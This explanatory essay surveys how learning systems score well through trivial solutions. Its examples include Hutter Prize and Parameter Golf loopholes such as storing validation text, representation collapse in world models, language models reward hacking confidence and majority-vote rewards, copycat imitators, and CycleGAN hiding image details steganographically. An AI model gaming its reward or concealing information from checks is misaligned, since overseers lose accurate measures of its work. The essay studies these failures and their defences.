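The Hutter Prize shows how to prevent trivial systems from scoring well. Marcus Hutter, who researches the theory of artificial intelligence, has funded the contest since 2006, and it now pays for shorter lossless compressions of a fixed one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* explains that the contest uses file size because it can be measured exactly, while intelligence is hard to define. The argument is that a program has to use much of what a reader knows to predict encyclopedia text well.

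If the contest counted only the compressed archive, an entrant could submit an empty archive and a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that prints the whole extract. The table shows this entry and three others, using round figures and a good compressor similar to the current record-holder.

| Entry | Decompressor, MB | Archive, MB | Score if only the archive counts | Score if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
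| Program that prints a stored copy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Program that copies an uncompressed archive | Almost 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good compressor | 0.5 | 110 | 110 | 110.5 |
| Good compressor with its archive moved into the program | 110.5 | 0 | 0 | 110.5 |

Once both parts count, moving data from one to the other gains nothing. This is a two-part code. If a model M gives the data X probability P(X|M), the total is

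code length = length of M + log₂(1 / P(X|M))

A model that has memorised the data gives it probability 1, so encoding the data with the model takes 0 bits, but the model's description is then at least as long as the best compressed version of the data. A model that treats all files of the same length as equally likely has a short description, but the data encoded with it is as long as the original file. To do well on the total length, a model has to capture regularities that save more bits than they take to describe.

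The two parts must have equal weight. If the model counted for only half its length, the entrant in the last row of the table could score about 55 MB instead of 110. Penalties that count a model's parameters instead of its bits are even worse because, as the Hutter Prize page points out, a single real number with enough digits could encode the whole extract. The Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical penalty for extra parameters, would penalize that number by 1, and the Bayesian information criterion would penalize it by about 15.

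Hutter wants entrants to submit the compressor as well as the decompressor, because the learning happens during compression. This requirement creates another loophole. An entrant could submit a compressor that only produces an empty archive and put the real archive inside the decompressor. The total would be no higher than for an honest entry. The Hutter Prize rules therefore count a separately submitted decompressor twice, unless it is the same program as the compressor, so hiding 110 MB there would add 220 MB to the total. They also forbid programs to read other files or use the network. The Large Text Compression Benchmark, a related ranking with looser hardware limits, likewise counts any dictionaries that a decompressor needs.

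The repair seems to work. Orav and Knoll report in *fx2-cmix* that their winning entry of September 2024 had a compressor of 441,463 bytes and a self-extracting archive of 110,351,665 bytes. The compressor is 0.4% of the total, so almost none of the score depends on whether entrants put information in the compressor or the archive.

Counting the model's size rules out large trained networks such as Llama 2, whose parameters take up far more space than the extract. But an entrant can submit an untrained network and the code that trains it. The network predicts each piece of text, encodes it, and only then learns from it. The decompressor repeats the same steps, so the submission doesn't need to include the trained parameters. Memorisation doesn't help much, because the network must predict each passage before seeing it.

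The rules explicitly allow entrants to tune their programs to the test file. Every bit of tuning adds a bit to the total size, so tuning improves the score only where it exploits some regularity in the extract. Whether the winning programs are intelligent is a separate question. The essay *hutter prize* praises the size rule for reducing cheating to description length, but argues that short programs can be useless when they need absurd amounts of computing time. It notes that when the Large Text Compression Benchmark relaxed its hardware limits, a neural network with 56 million parameters beat the type of program that wins the prize. The size rule stops entrants from storing the answer without adding to their total size, but it can't ensure that the most capable method gets the best score under a particular time limit.

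### Answers stored under a size limit

A 2026 contest showed that a limit on size is weaker than a penalty for size. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the task, which was to train the best language model in ten minutes, with the code and the model's parameters together taking up no more than 16 MB. The score was the model's code length for a fixed set of validation text, in bits per byte, and lower was better. Submissions within the limit got no better score for being smaller.

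In March 2026, *SOTA Attempt* (spokane-way, 2026) filled 8.75 MB of that space with part of the validation text. The evaluation program gave any correctly stored text a code length of zero. The entry averaged 1.0238 bits per byte over three training runs, below the contest's best verified score of 1.058. An organiser replied that this "isn't really a valid submission", although it would make some sense in a text-compression benchmark, and offered to keep it as an example outside the official records.

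Another entry of the same kind, ibarrajo, in *Record*, stored 6.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), or 10% of the validation text, and scored 1.0539 bits per byte. The stored tenth added nothing to the total, so the model must have averaged 1.0539 / 0.9, or about 1.17 bits per byte, on the rest. The stored answers therefore improved the score by about 0.12 without making the model any better at predicting text.

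The entrants had some reason to think this was allowed. The contest's documentation, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, let them use training data during evaluation as long as it fitted within the 16 MB, and they applied the same logic to the answers. Under a two-part code, which counts the stored bytes towards the score, the trick would have worsened the score. ibarrajo stored the answers with LZMA, a general-purpose compressor that needs more bits for ordinary text than a trained language model does.

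### Rewarding improvement in compression

Schmidhuber's compression progress favours neither long codes nor short ones, because it pays only for improvement:

reward = bits the old compressor needs for the history − bits the new compressor needs for the same history

Both terms need to use the same history. If the agent compared the old compressor on yesterday's data with the new one on today's, it could earn a reward by walking from a busy street to a blank wall, which is easier to compress.

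The four sensor streams from the earlier example show what this reward favours. Suppose the compressor starts by treating every stream as coin flips, so that each takes 1,000 bits. Ignoring the few bits needed to describe each rule, learning that a stream is constant saves all 1,000 bits, which is the largest reward of the four but can be earned only once. Learning that a stream strictly alternates saves 999 bits, and learning that it switches one time in ten saves about 530. Nothing can be saved on a stream of real coin flips.

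An agent could do well by finding an endless supply of new but trivial regularities. Imagine a television that shows a random picture of 1,000 black or white pixels for ten frames before changing to another. A compressor that treats every pixel as a coin flip needs 10,000 bits for the ten frames. Once it has memorised the picture, it needs about 1,000 bits to store it and almost nothing for the repeats, so the agent gains about 9,000 bits. The agent can then do the same with the next picture, although nothing it has memorised will help.

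Whether this works depends on the compressor. One that keeps recent frames and checks for repeats will soon learn the general rule that each picture lasts ten frames, and after that the television produces no more reward. A neural network that has to adjust its parameters to every new picture may keep earning rewards indefinitely.

Forgetting is another possible source of reward. Suppose a network saves 500 bits by learning the layout of one room, then forgets it while learning another room that also saves 500 bits. If compression is measured only over recent data, the agent earns 500 bits each time it changes rooms and can go back and forth forever. Schmidhuber's agent guards against this by keeping its whole history, so the loss from forgetting one room cancels the gain from learning the other. But compressing a lifetime of data again after every improvement soon requires a lot of computation.

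In *Intrinsically Motivated Neuroevolution for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Cuccu, Luciw, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2011) evolved neural networks to solve Mountain Car from camera-like images. A compressor, trained on images that the population had collected, reduced each image to a small set of numbers that the networks took as input. The networks also earned a reward for finding images that the compressor reconstructed poorly. The method solved the task, but this reward depends on the size of the compressor's error, not on how much the error falls, so a network could score well by finding static, as with other prediction-error rewards. Standard Mountain Car has no source of static, so the experiment did not test for this.

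## What happens when a system predicts something it produces itself?

An agent can make its surroundings easier to predict, but its predictions still have to match its sensor readings. Many recent systems predict their own internal features instead, so training can make those features easier to predict without changing anything in the world. Language models rewarded for their own confidence have a similar weakness, because the same model produces both the answers and the score.

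### How constant features give zero error

A world model predicts the results of actions so that an agent can plan. A model that predicts the next camera image pixel by pixel spends much of its capacity on details that don't matter for control. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by using two networks. The encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features, and the predictor uses the current features and the action to predict the next features:

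target = encoder(next observation)

error = |predictor(encoder(current observation), action) − target|²

Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to lower the error. If the encoder gives every observation the same features and the predictor always outputs those features, the error is zero on any data. This is called representation collapse, and it makes the model useless for planning because its features are the same in every situation.

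Merely shrinking the features also lowers the error. With a linear predictor, dividing every feature by 10 divides the squared error by 100, although the predictions are no better relative to the size of the features. A model that predicts pixels can't lower its error this way, because training does not change the pixels.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2022) contrasts this with value learning, in which an agent learns to predict its future reward. Value learning also uses the agent's own later predictions as targets, but each target includes a reward the agent actually received, which has no counterpart in the JEPA error.

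### Partial collapse

In complete collapse, every feature is constant. In partial or dimensional collapse, the features still vary, but in fewer independent directions than there are features. For example, an encoder with two features might always give them the same value. The second feature then adds no information, but checking each feature separately won't reveal this because both still vary.

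*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) describes a network, trained on the ImageNet photographs, whose 128 features did not vary along some directions. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) argues that collapse is a matter of degree, and that partial collapse causes one popular method's poor results on smaller networks.

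Unused directions are sometimes harmless. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder with 64 features on images of a single dot that could move in two dimensions. Nearly all the variation in the features was along two directions, which is all the dot's position requires. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) likewise finds that dimensional collapse can help.

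### How the main defences work

**Contrastive examples.** The encoder has to help pick out the true later observation from a batch of candidates. With 256 candidates, constant features give each a probability of 1/256, so identifying the right one takes 8 bits. An encoder that distinguishes the candidates needs fewer bits. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) proves that, for one such loss, training can always improve on constant features with a small change, provided some encoder places the true later observation closer than the average candidate. However, the ImageNet network with 128 features also used contrastive training, so this defence can prevent complete collapse but still allow partial collapse.

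One way to prevent collapse is to use prediction targets that training cannot change. The simplest version freezes an encoder already trained on other images, but the frozen encoder can't learn what matters in the new environment.

A second version computes the targets with a slowly moving copy of the encoder, which might move 1% of the way towards the current encoder at each update. A third uses a stop-gradient, so the program treats the target as a fixed number when updating the encoder. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the developers of BYOL, an image-learning method, thought the slowly moving copy was essential, but Chen and He later found that the stop-gradient was critical.

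It is not obvious why a stop-gradient should work, because constant features still give zero error. Tang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, training never reaches them:

1. The predictor learns much faster than the encoder, so it is always the best linear predictor for the current features.
2. The remaining error is uncorrelated with the current features. Otherwise, a better linear predictor would exist.
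3. Because the target is fixed during the update, this remaining error alone determines how the encoder changes. If we write each feature as a vector with one entry per state of the world, the change is at right angles to every feature vector.
4. A change at right angles to a vector turns it without shortening it. All the feature vectors therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them.

If Φ is the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors, ΦᵀΦ stays constant, so features that start out different cannot merge or shrink to zero. At most one feature can end up with the same value in every state, because the vectors of two such features would point along the same line.

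Tang and colleagues tested this in 100 small, randomly generated worlds, starting with two feature vectors at right angles. The vectors stayed nearly at right angles with a stop-gradient and an optimal predictor, but began to line up when the team removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

The proof assumes a linear encoder, an optimal predictor at every moment and infinitely small updates. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) also proves that a stop-gradient prevents collapse in linear models. Deep networks only approximate these conditions, and Hu found near-collapse with a slowly moving target. On images of a simulated pendulum, the effective rank, which roughly counts the directions in use, was 1.6 out of 32.

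A variance penalty applies when a feature varies too little across a batch of observations, and a covariance penalty applies when two features rise and fall together. An encoder that duplicates a feature can avoid the first penalty but not the second. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) likewise treats complete collapse as a problem of variance and partial collapse as a problem of correlation.

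These penalties can be hard to balance. PLDM, an earlier world model, had seven terms in its training objective and six weights to tune. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) replaced all but the prediction error with a single penalty. It projects the features onto 1,024 random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a bell curve, which penalises both constant and duplicated features.

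In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder. Each figure is an average over three training runs tested on the same 50 trials, so the lead over DINO-WM is two trials in 50. LeWorldModel did worse than both rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this environment has too little variety to fill a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions.

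Ivashkov and colleagues' only defence against collapse was a network that infers the agent's action, as in the curiosity methods based on controllable features. If the features are constant, this network can do no better than predict the average action. When they removed it, the encoder partly collapsed, and in Push-T a linear readout of the features explained 29% of the variance in the agent's position, down from 99%.

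Their model matched the bell-curve penalty on three tasks and beat it by 84% to 59% on the fourth, in which a robot arm moves a cube. The size of that lead is uncertain because *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 73% for LeWorldModel on the same task, and 69% with action prediction added.

Here too, the features leave out whatever the agent cannot control. In one test, the encoder ignored a second dot that moved at random. Ivashkov and colleagues consider this an advantage. It may be one when the task is moving a cube, but a delivery robot trained this way might ignore pedestrians.

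The planning systems MuZero and TD-MPC2 train their features to predict reward and value. If one situation leads to 10 points and another to none, constant features cannot predict both. However, the features then depend on that particular reward, and the protection against constant features weakens when rewards are rare. If the reward is zero almost everywhere, constant features predict it almost perfectly.

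### Is collapse a solved problem?

Some researchers now treat collapse as a solved engineering problem. *UniJEPA* (2026) extends LeWorldModel's penalty to a model of both images and video, and proves that the penalty prevents collapse. It is also fairly easy to tune. LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T stayed above 80% when Maes and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.2. In Hu's tests, models trained with this penalty or with variance and covariance penalties used 25 to 32 of 32 directions, and almost always reached goals three steps away.

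Others argue that each defence only replaces one trivial solution with another. Suppose the background differs between recordings but never changes within one. Features that describe only the background vary widely across a batch, so they can satisfy the penalties, and they are perfectly predictable from one moment to the next, but they contain no information about the effects of the agent's actions.

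*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) describes an experiment with images of three dots, one of them stationary and one controlled by the agent. Encoders trained contrastively or with variance and covariance penalties recorded only the stationary dot. An encoder trained to predict the action recorded the controlled dot but not the stationary one. A model that reconstructed the images recorded both.

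Qiao and colleagues call a similar failure causal dynamics information collapse. They point out that penalties on a batch of features ignore which action produced each observation, so they cannot detect that the effects of actions are missing. In Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials with clean images but only 15.3% with noisy ones. Their own model, which adds action prediction and some training on noisy images, matched that score on clean images and reached 81.5% on noisy ones. Changing the action altered their model's predictions 19 times as much as the noise did, compared with 2.4 times for LeWorldModel.

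Training on noise probably accounts for some of this gain. But Qiao and colleagues also tested both models on images with exaggerated colours, which neither had seen in training, and success rose from 14% to 62%.

Hu tested whether features can identify irreversible steps, such as tipping over a cup or walking off a cliff. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen irreversible step looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

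| Defence | Cup | Cliff | Box-pushing | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly moving target | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Variance and covariance penalties | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bell-curve penalty | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Hu's contrastive loss | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The comparison favours Hu's method because it measures how far it is to get back from a state, while the others use an ordinary distance that is the same in both directions. When Hu used an ordinary distance with the contrastive loss, it scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the first three tasks and 0.43 on the pendulum. The images were also only 32 × 32 pixels.

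Still, the weakness affected planning. When the goal was 40 steps away in the cup task, the three other methods failed in 38% to 52% of trials, while Hu's method never failed. The models that used penalties did hardly any better when given perfect predictions of what each action would do, so the problem was in the features.

A system can keep representing features that are hard to predict. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light, whose next colour may be unpredictable but whose current colour helps to predict whether cars will stop. In controlled experiments, such features could become better represented when they helped to predict others.

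The two views are compatible. The newer penalties seem to prevent constant features, at least in small simulations, but a guarantee against collapse applies only to how the features vary. The features could still lack information a planner needs, because neither the prediction error nor the penalty measures whether they contain it.

### Language models that score their own answers

Developers often train language models on mathematics by rewarding answers that match a known solution. Known solutions are expensive to collect, so in 2025 several groups tried rewards computed from the model's own outputs. *TTRL* (2025) samples many answers to each question and rewards those that match the most common one. Other methods reward confidence, for example by giving higher scores when the model's next-word probabilities have low entropy.

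*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for low-entropy predictions improved its reasoning, without using any correct answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that, early in training, such rewards matched or beat training on known solutions for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

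Accuracy fell when training continued. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the model at first performed about as well as one trained on correct answers, but then began reward hacking, optimising agreement among its answers instead of correctness. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training on correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy later fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

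They tuned the settings of five such rewards separately, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The outputs degenerated differently depending on the reward.

| Reward | What raises it | What happened to the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement among the model's answers | Accuracy declined slowly |
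| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of all the word probabilities | Answers became very short |
| Low entropy at each word | Low average uncertainty | Text became repetitive |
| Average log probability of the chosen words | Likely words throughout | Text became repetitive |

Short answers score higher under the third reward because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer scores 0.35 and a 100-word answer scores 0.00003. When the reward is based on a per-word average, padded answers score higher instead. For example, if a 50-word answer has an average entropy of 1 bit per word, adding 150 repeated words at 0.02 bits each lowers the average to about 0.27 bits without improving the answer.

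### Why accuracy rises before it falls

He et al. explain the early gains as sharpening, in which training strengthens preferences the model already has. For majority voting, they show that fully optimising one round of the reward multiplies the odds of the most popular answer by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If β is 1 and the most popular answer starts with a probability of 40%, it rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

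Sharpening makes the model settle on its most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly 40% of the time, and the correct answer is its most common one on 60 of them. Sharpening raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, because the model stops giving the less common wrong answers on those 60 questions. On the other 40, it stops giving the correct answer.

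He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened its initial preference.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the later fall in accuracy. The mathematical result assumes that the most popular answer to each question never changes, which would keep accuracy on the 100 questions at 60%. Accuracy can collapse only if wrong answers replace correct ones as the most popular. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer keeps its majority.

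He and colleagues suspect that training on many problems shifts the model's overall behaviour, so a change learned on one question affects its answers to others. Training can end in a trivial solution, much like constant features. If a model answers "7" to every question, its answers always agree and it earns the full majority-vote reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a model settles on a consistent wrong answer and collapses if this strategy persists.

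### What delays the fall

Small training sets helped most clearly. Over 600 steps, He et al. saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistently saw reward hacking with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was almost always wrong still improved accuracy on separate competition problems. This suggests that some of the early gain does not come from learning correct answers. He et al. cite earlier work that attributes it to learning the right output format.

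The starting model also mattered. With majority voting, the share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a related model that developers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The larger base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one of its models, which was specialized for mathematics, stayed stable under long training with majority voting. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was self-certainty.

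He and colleagues used this weakness as a diagnostic. They trained seven models with settings chosen to cause rapid collapse, which took between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training on correct answers.

Other groups have changed the reward. *Co-rewarding* compares different views of the data or takes the reward from something other than the current model, much as a slowly moving target does for features. It reports stable training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), EVOL-RL adds a reward for novel reasoning to the majority vote to counter collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check popular answers.

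He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of rewards based on a model's own outputs. Their evidence is strong for the five rewards they compared, but they did most of the tuning on one small model. They also did not test rewards taken from a separate or slower-changing model, which may well stay stable for longer. Stability would not make those rewards accurate, though, because if a model misinterprets a question the same way every time, its answers will agree however the question is phrased.

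## When do agents copy their input or memorise the test?

A system that cannot make its data or targets easier can still score well without doing the intended work. It can copy an input to its output if the right answer resembles that input, or memorise the test if the test repeats.

### The oscillator that became a radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Engineers usually set its timing with capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip when the frequency is low. Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles a second, using ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer built each candidate as a real circuit by setting switches on a board to connect the transistors. It then measured the output for about two thousandths of a second and bred from the circuits that scored best.

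In preliminary experiments, Layzell rewarded only oscillation. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring almost never meets, so selection had no oscillating circuits to favour. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise. The resulting fitness function, given in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), adds the signal's amplitude to a bonus for a steady frequency close to the target.

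Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, all within 1% of the target frequency. But when Layzell examined some high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, they gave only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves happened to stay steady enough during the brief measurement to score well. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

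Bird and Layzell report no fix. Measuring for longer would probably have exposed the unsteady frequency. Dropping the reward for amplitude would have removed the incentive to amplify noise, but the search needed that reward to get started. Even the real oscillators sometimes depended on their surroundings, and some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged.

Layzell wanted an oscillator, and by that standard the radio is a pass-through solution. The paper still treats it as another kind of success, because the circuits had been given no information about radio waves. As far as the paper's authors knew, the radio was only the second device to have constructed a new sensor in a way comparable to natural evolution.

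### Forecasts that repeat the last value

In forecasting, a simpler version of pass-through is to predict that the next value will equal the current one. Suppose a thermometer reads 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17 and 19 degrees at successive hours. Repeating the last reading gives errors of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 degrees for the six later readings, and their squares add up to 15. Always predicting the average of those six readings, 15 degrees, gives squared errors that add up to 42. The usual score, the share of variance explained, is therefore 1 − 15/42, or 64%, even though this method ignores the upward trend. Predicting the last reading plus 1.5 degrees would score 96%.

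Copying scores even better when the data change more slowly. If the series has no long-term trend and neighbouring values have correlation ρ, copying explains a fraction 2ρ − 1 of the variance. A correlation of 0.75 gives 50%, and 0.99 gives 98%.

For daily share prices, copying the input can even beat trained models. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compares forecasts of the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Repeating today's level gave a typical error of 53.16 points and a correlation of 0.997 with the true values. The best of five linear models had an error of 54.63. The best single-layer LSTM, a neural network with a memory, averaged 54.06 over 30 training runs.

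This shows that a correlation of 0.997 is no evidence of skill, but it doesn't prove that the network copies, since a different rule could produce a similar error. Copying may be close to the best possible forecast here, because daily price changes are nearly random. If so, the mistake is treating the score as a sign of understanding, and a better network would not help.

Published results can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that a model with an actual error of about 55 points can appear to have an error of about 34 if researchers smooth the test data, report only their best run and leave out the comparison with copying. Graphs can also mislead. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that a copied forecast, drawn over the true series, looks like the same line moved slightly to the right. It can seem accurate because the eye follows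 the small horizontal gap between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical gap.

The same problem affects world models, because successive camera images are often nearly identical and so are their features. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, first found the problem in their own navigation model. The model explained 97.94% of the variance in its target, but copying the previous features explained 99.62%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

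They then tested four publicly released world models and found that copying explained more than half the variance in 28 of 38 combinations of model, environment and method of reading out the features. The trained models still beat copying on every measure of visual features. LeWorldModel, for example, explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 81.0% for copying. Its penalty against collapse would not have prevented copying, because features can vary widely across a batch of images and still change very little from one moment to the next.

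Other published results fared worse. The paper that introduced DINO-WM compared DINO-WM's predicted images with those of four rival methods on Push-T, a block-pushing task. On a measure of visual error where lower is better, DINO-WM scored 0.007 and the rivals scored between 0.039 and 0.063. Showing the previous frame again scores 0.035, which is better than all four rivals. Some of the rivals' error may come from the networks that turn features back into images, and the gap between the closest rival and the repeated frame is small enough to be noise.

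Surazhsky and colleagues recommend measuring every model against copying:

lift = 1 − (model's squared error / copying's squared error)

Lift is 0 for a model that does no better than copying and 1 for a perfect model. In the temperature example, adding 1.5 degrees gives a lift of 0.9. Unlike the share of variance explained, lift doesn't depend on how the features are grouped. An untrained version of DINO-WM's predictor explained 54% of the variance under one grouping and scored −57% under another, but its lift was −28.4 under both.

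Adding a step counter to the features raises lift even though the model has learned nothing more about the world, because copying gets the counter wrong every time and the model predicts it easily. Lift is still much better than no comparison. Of 14 recent papers that reported how well a world model predicts, 11 gave no simple baseline.

A forecaster can also copy from further back than the last value. Context parroting finds an earlier stretch of the series that resembles the latest one, then repeats whatever followed it. *Context parroting* (2025) reports that this method beat several leading general-purpose forecasting networks on dynamical systems, including chaotic ones. At least one of those networks, Chronos, seems to use a similar strategy. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), this helps Chronos on a plain repeating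 wave. But on a wave that first grew and then shrank, Chronos matched the latest stretch to an early one and predicted that the shrinking wave would grow.

### Imitators that repeat their last action

An imitation learner trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action. Expert actions usually change slowly, so the learner can predict most of them by copying the previous one.

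*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a car at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. If the recording has 60 steps of braking followed by 40 of acceleration, an imitator that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. On the road it repeats its own previous action instead, so it brakes at the first step and never moves.

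A learner can copy in this way only if its input reveals the previous action. A single camera image usually doesn't, but two successive images show whether the car is moving. This is why several earlier groups had found that imitators given more history predicted the expert's recorded actions better but did worse at the task.

Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, such as walking on two legs. They hid the speeds of the joints, so the imitator needed at least two observations to work out how it was moving. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with prediction errors about 3 to nearly 40 times lower. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. One walker fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have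 bent it.

Their fix adds a second network, trained to predict the expert's previous action from the imitator's internal features, and trains the imitator to make that prediction harder. The next action is often the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove useful information. They therefore give the second network the next action as well, which trains the imitator to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already reveal. They also limit how much information the features can carry.

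| Task | Reward with two observations | Reward with the fix | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-cheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Two-legged walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The fix also helped slightly in the sixth task, reaching for a target. In the hopper task, the training score was a poor measure of performance. With the second network alone, the imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action rose more than tenfold, yet its reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was not yet significant with image inputs.

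Self-driving research has a similar difficulty. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite a finding that a simple network given the car's own state could outperform much more complex systems, presumably because extending a car's current motion usually predicts its next few seconds well. They built a test in which a car with the same second of history has to reach several different destinations, some requiring a turn or lane change, so continuing the same motion cannot be right for all of them.

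In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older imitators, which output one best guess, relied too heavily on past actions. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, relied on them too little, and their actions depended on previous ones 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones strengthened this dependence and, combined with other changes, roughly tripled the success rate of policies given a long history.

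In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies and found that a long history is less harmful than earlier papers had suggested. With enough demonstrations and a suitable network, many policies did well without a special remedy. One popular network design failed badly on the same tasks, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. When long-history policies failed, it was usually because they handled the object poorly, and policies that handled it well generally also remembered what they had seen.

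Copying the last action is a real failure, but it doesn't explain every case in which more history hurts. *BPP* (2026) argues that long histories let robots pick up other irrelevant patterns, even when the input includes no record of past actions.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a 2017 image-translation method, shows that a system can copy its input without anyone seeing the copy. It learns to turn one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps, without matched pairs of images. One network turns photographs into maps, and a second turns maps into photographs. Training rewards the first for maps that look real, and rewards both if the second can reconstruct the original photograph from the map. The designers hoped that rewarding reconstruction would force the map to show what was in the photograph.

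Photographs with different roof colours or trees can correspond to the same map, so a map cannot visibly show every detail of a photograph. Yet Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN reconstructed photographs almost perfectly from the maps it had generated. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

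The first network had hidden the details in tiny variations of colour, which became visible when the experimenters increased the contrast. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so if each is raised or lowered by one level to record one bit, the image can hide about 24 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph.

Chu and colleagues confirmed this by damaging the maps. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise altered the visible map more but had little effect on the reconstruction, so the second network relied mainly on the hidden signal.

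This is reward hacking, though the solution was not entirely trivial, since the maps did look like maps. The pass-through defeated only the reconstruction score. This was possible because training adjusted both networks together, so one could learn to encode the hidden signal while the other learned to decode it.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, tested two ways to stop a network from hiding information about the original image in its translation. One adds faint noise to the translated image before reconstruction, which scrambles anything hidden there. The other trains an extra network to tell the original from its reconstruction, given both. To measure hiding, they replaced each colour in the translated image with the nearest colour that a real map would use, then recorded how much worse the reconstruction became.

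| Images | Hiding without a fix | With added noise | With the further network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes from a video game | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Aerial photographs | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |

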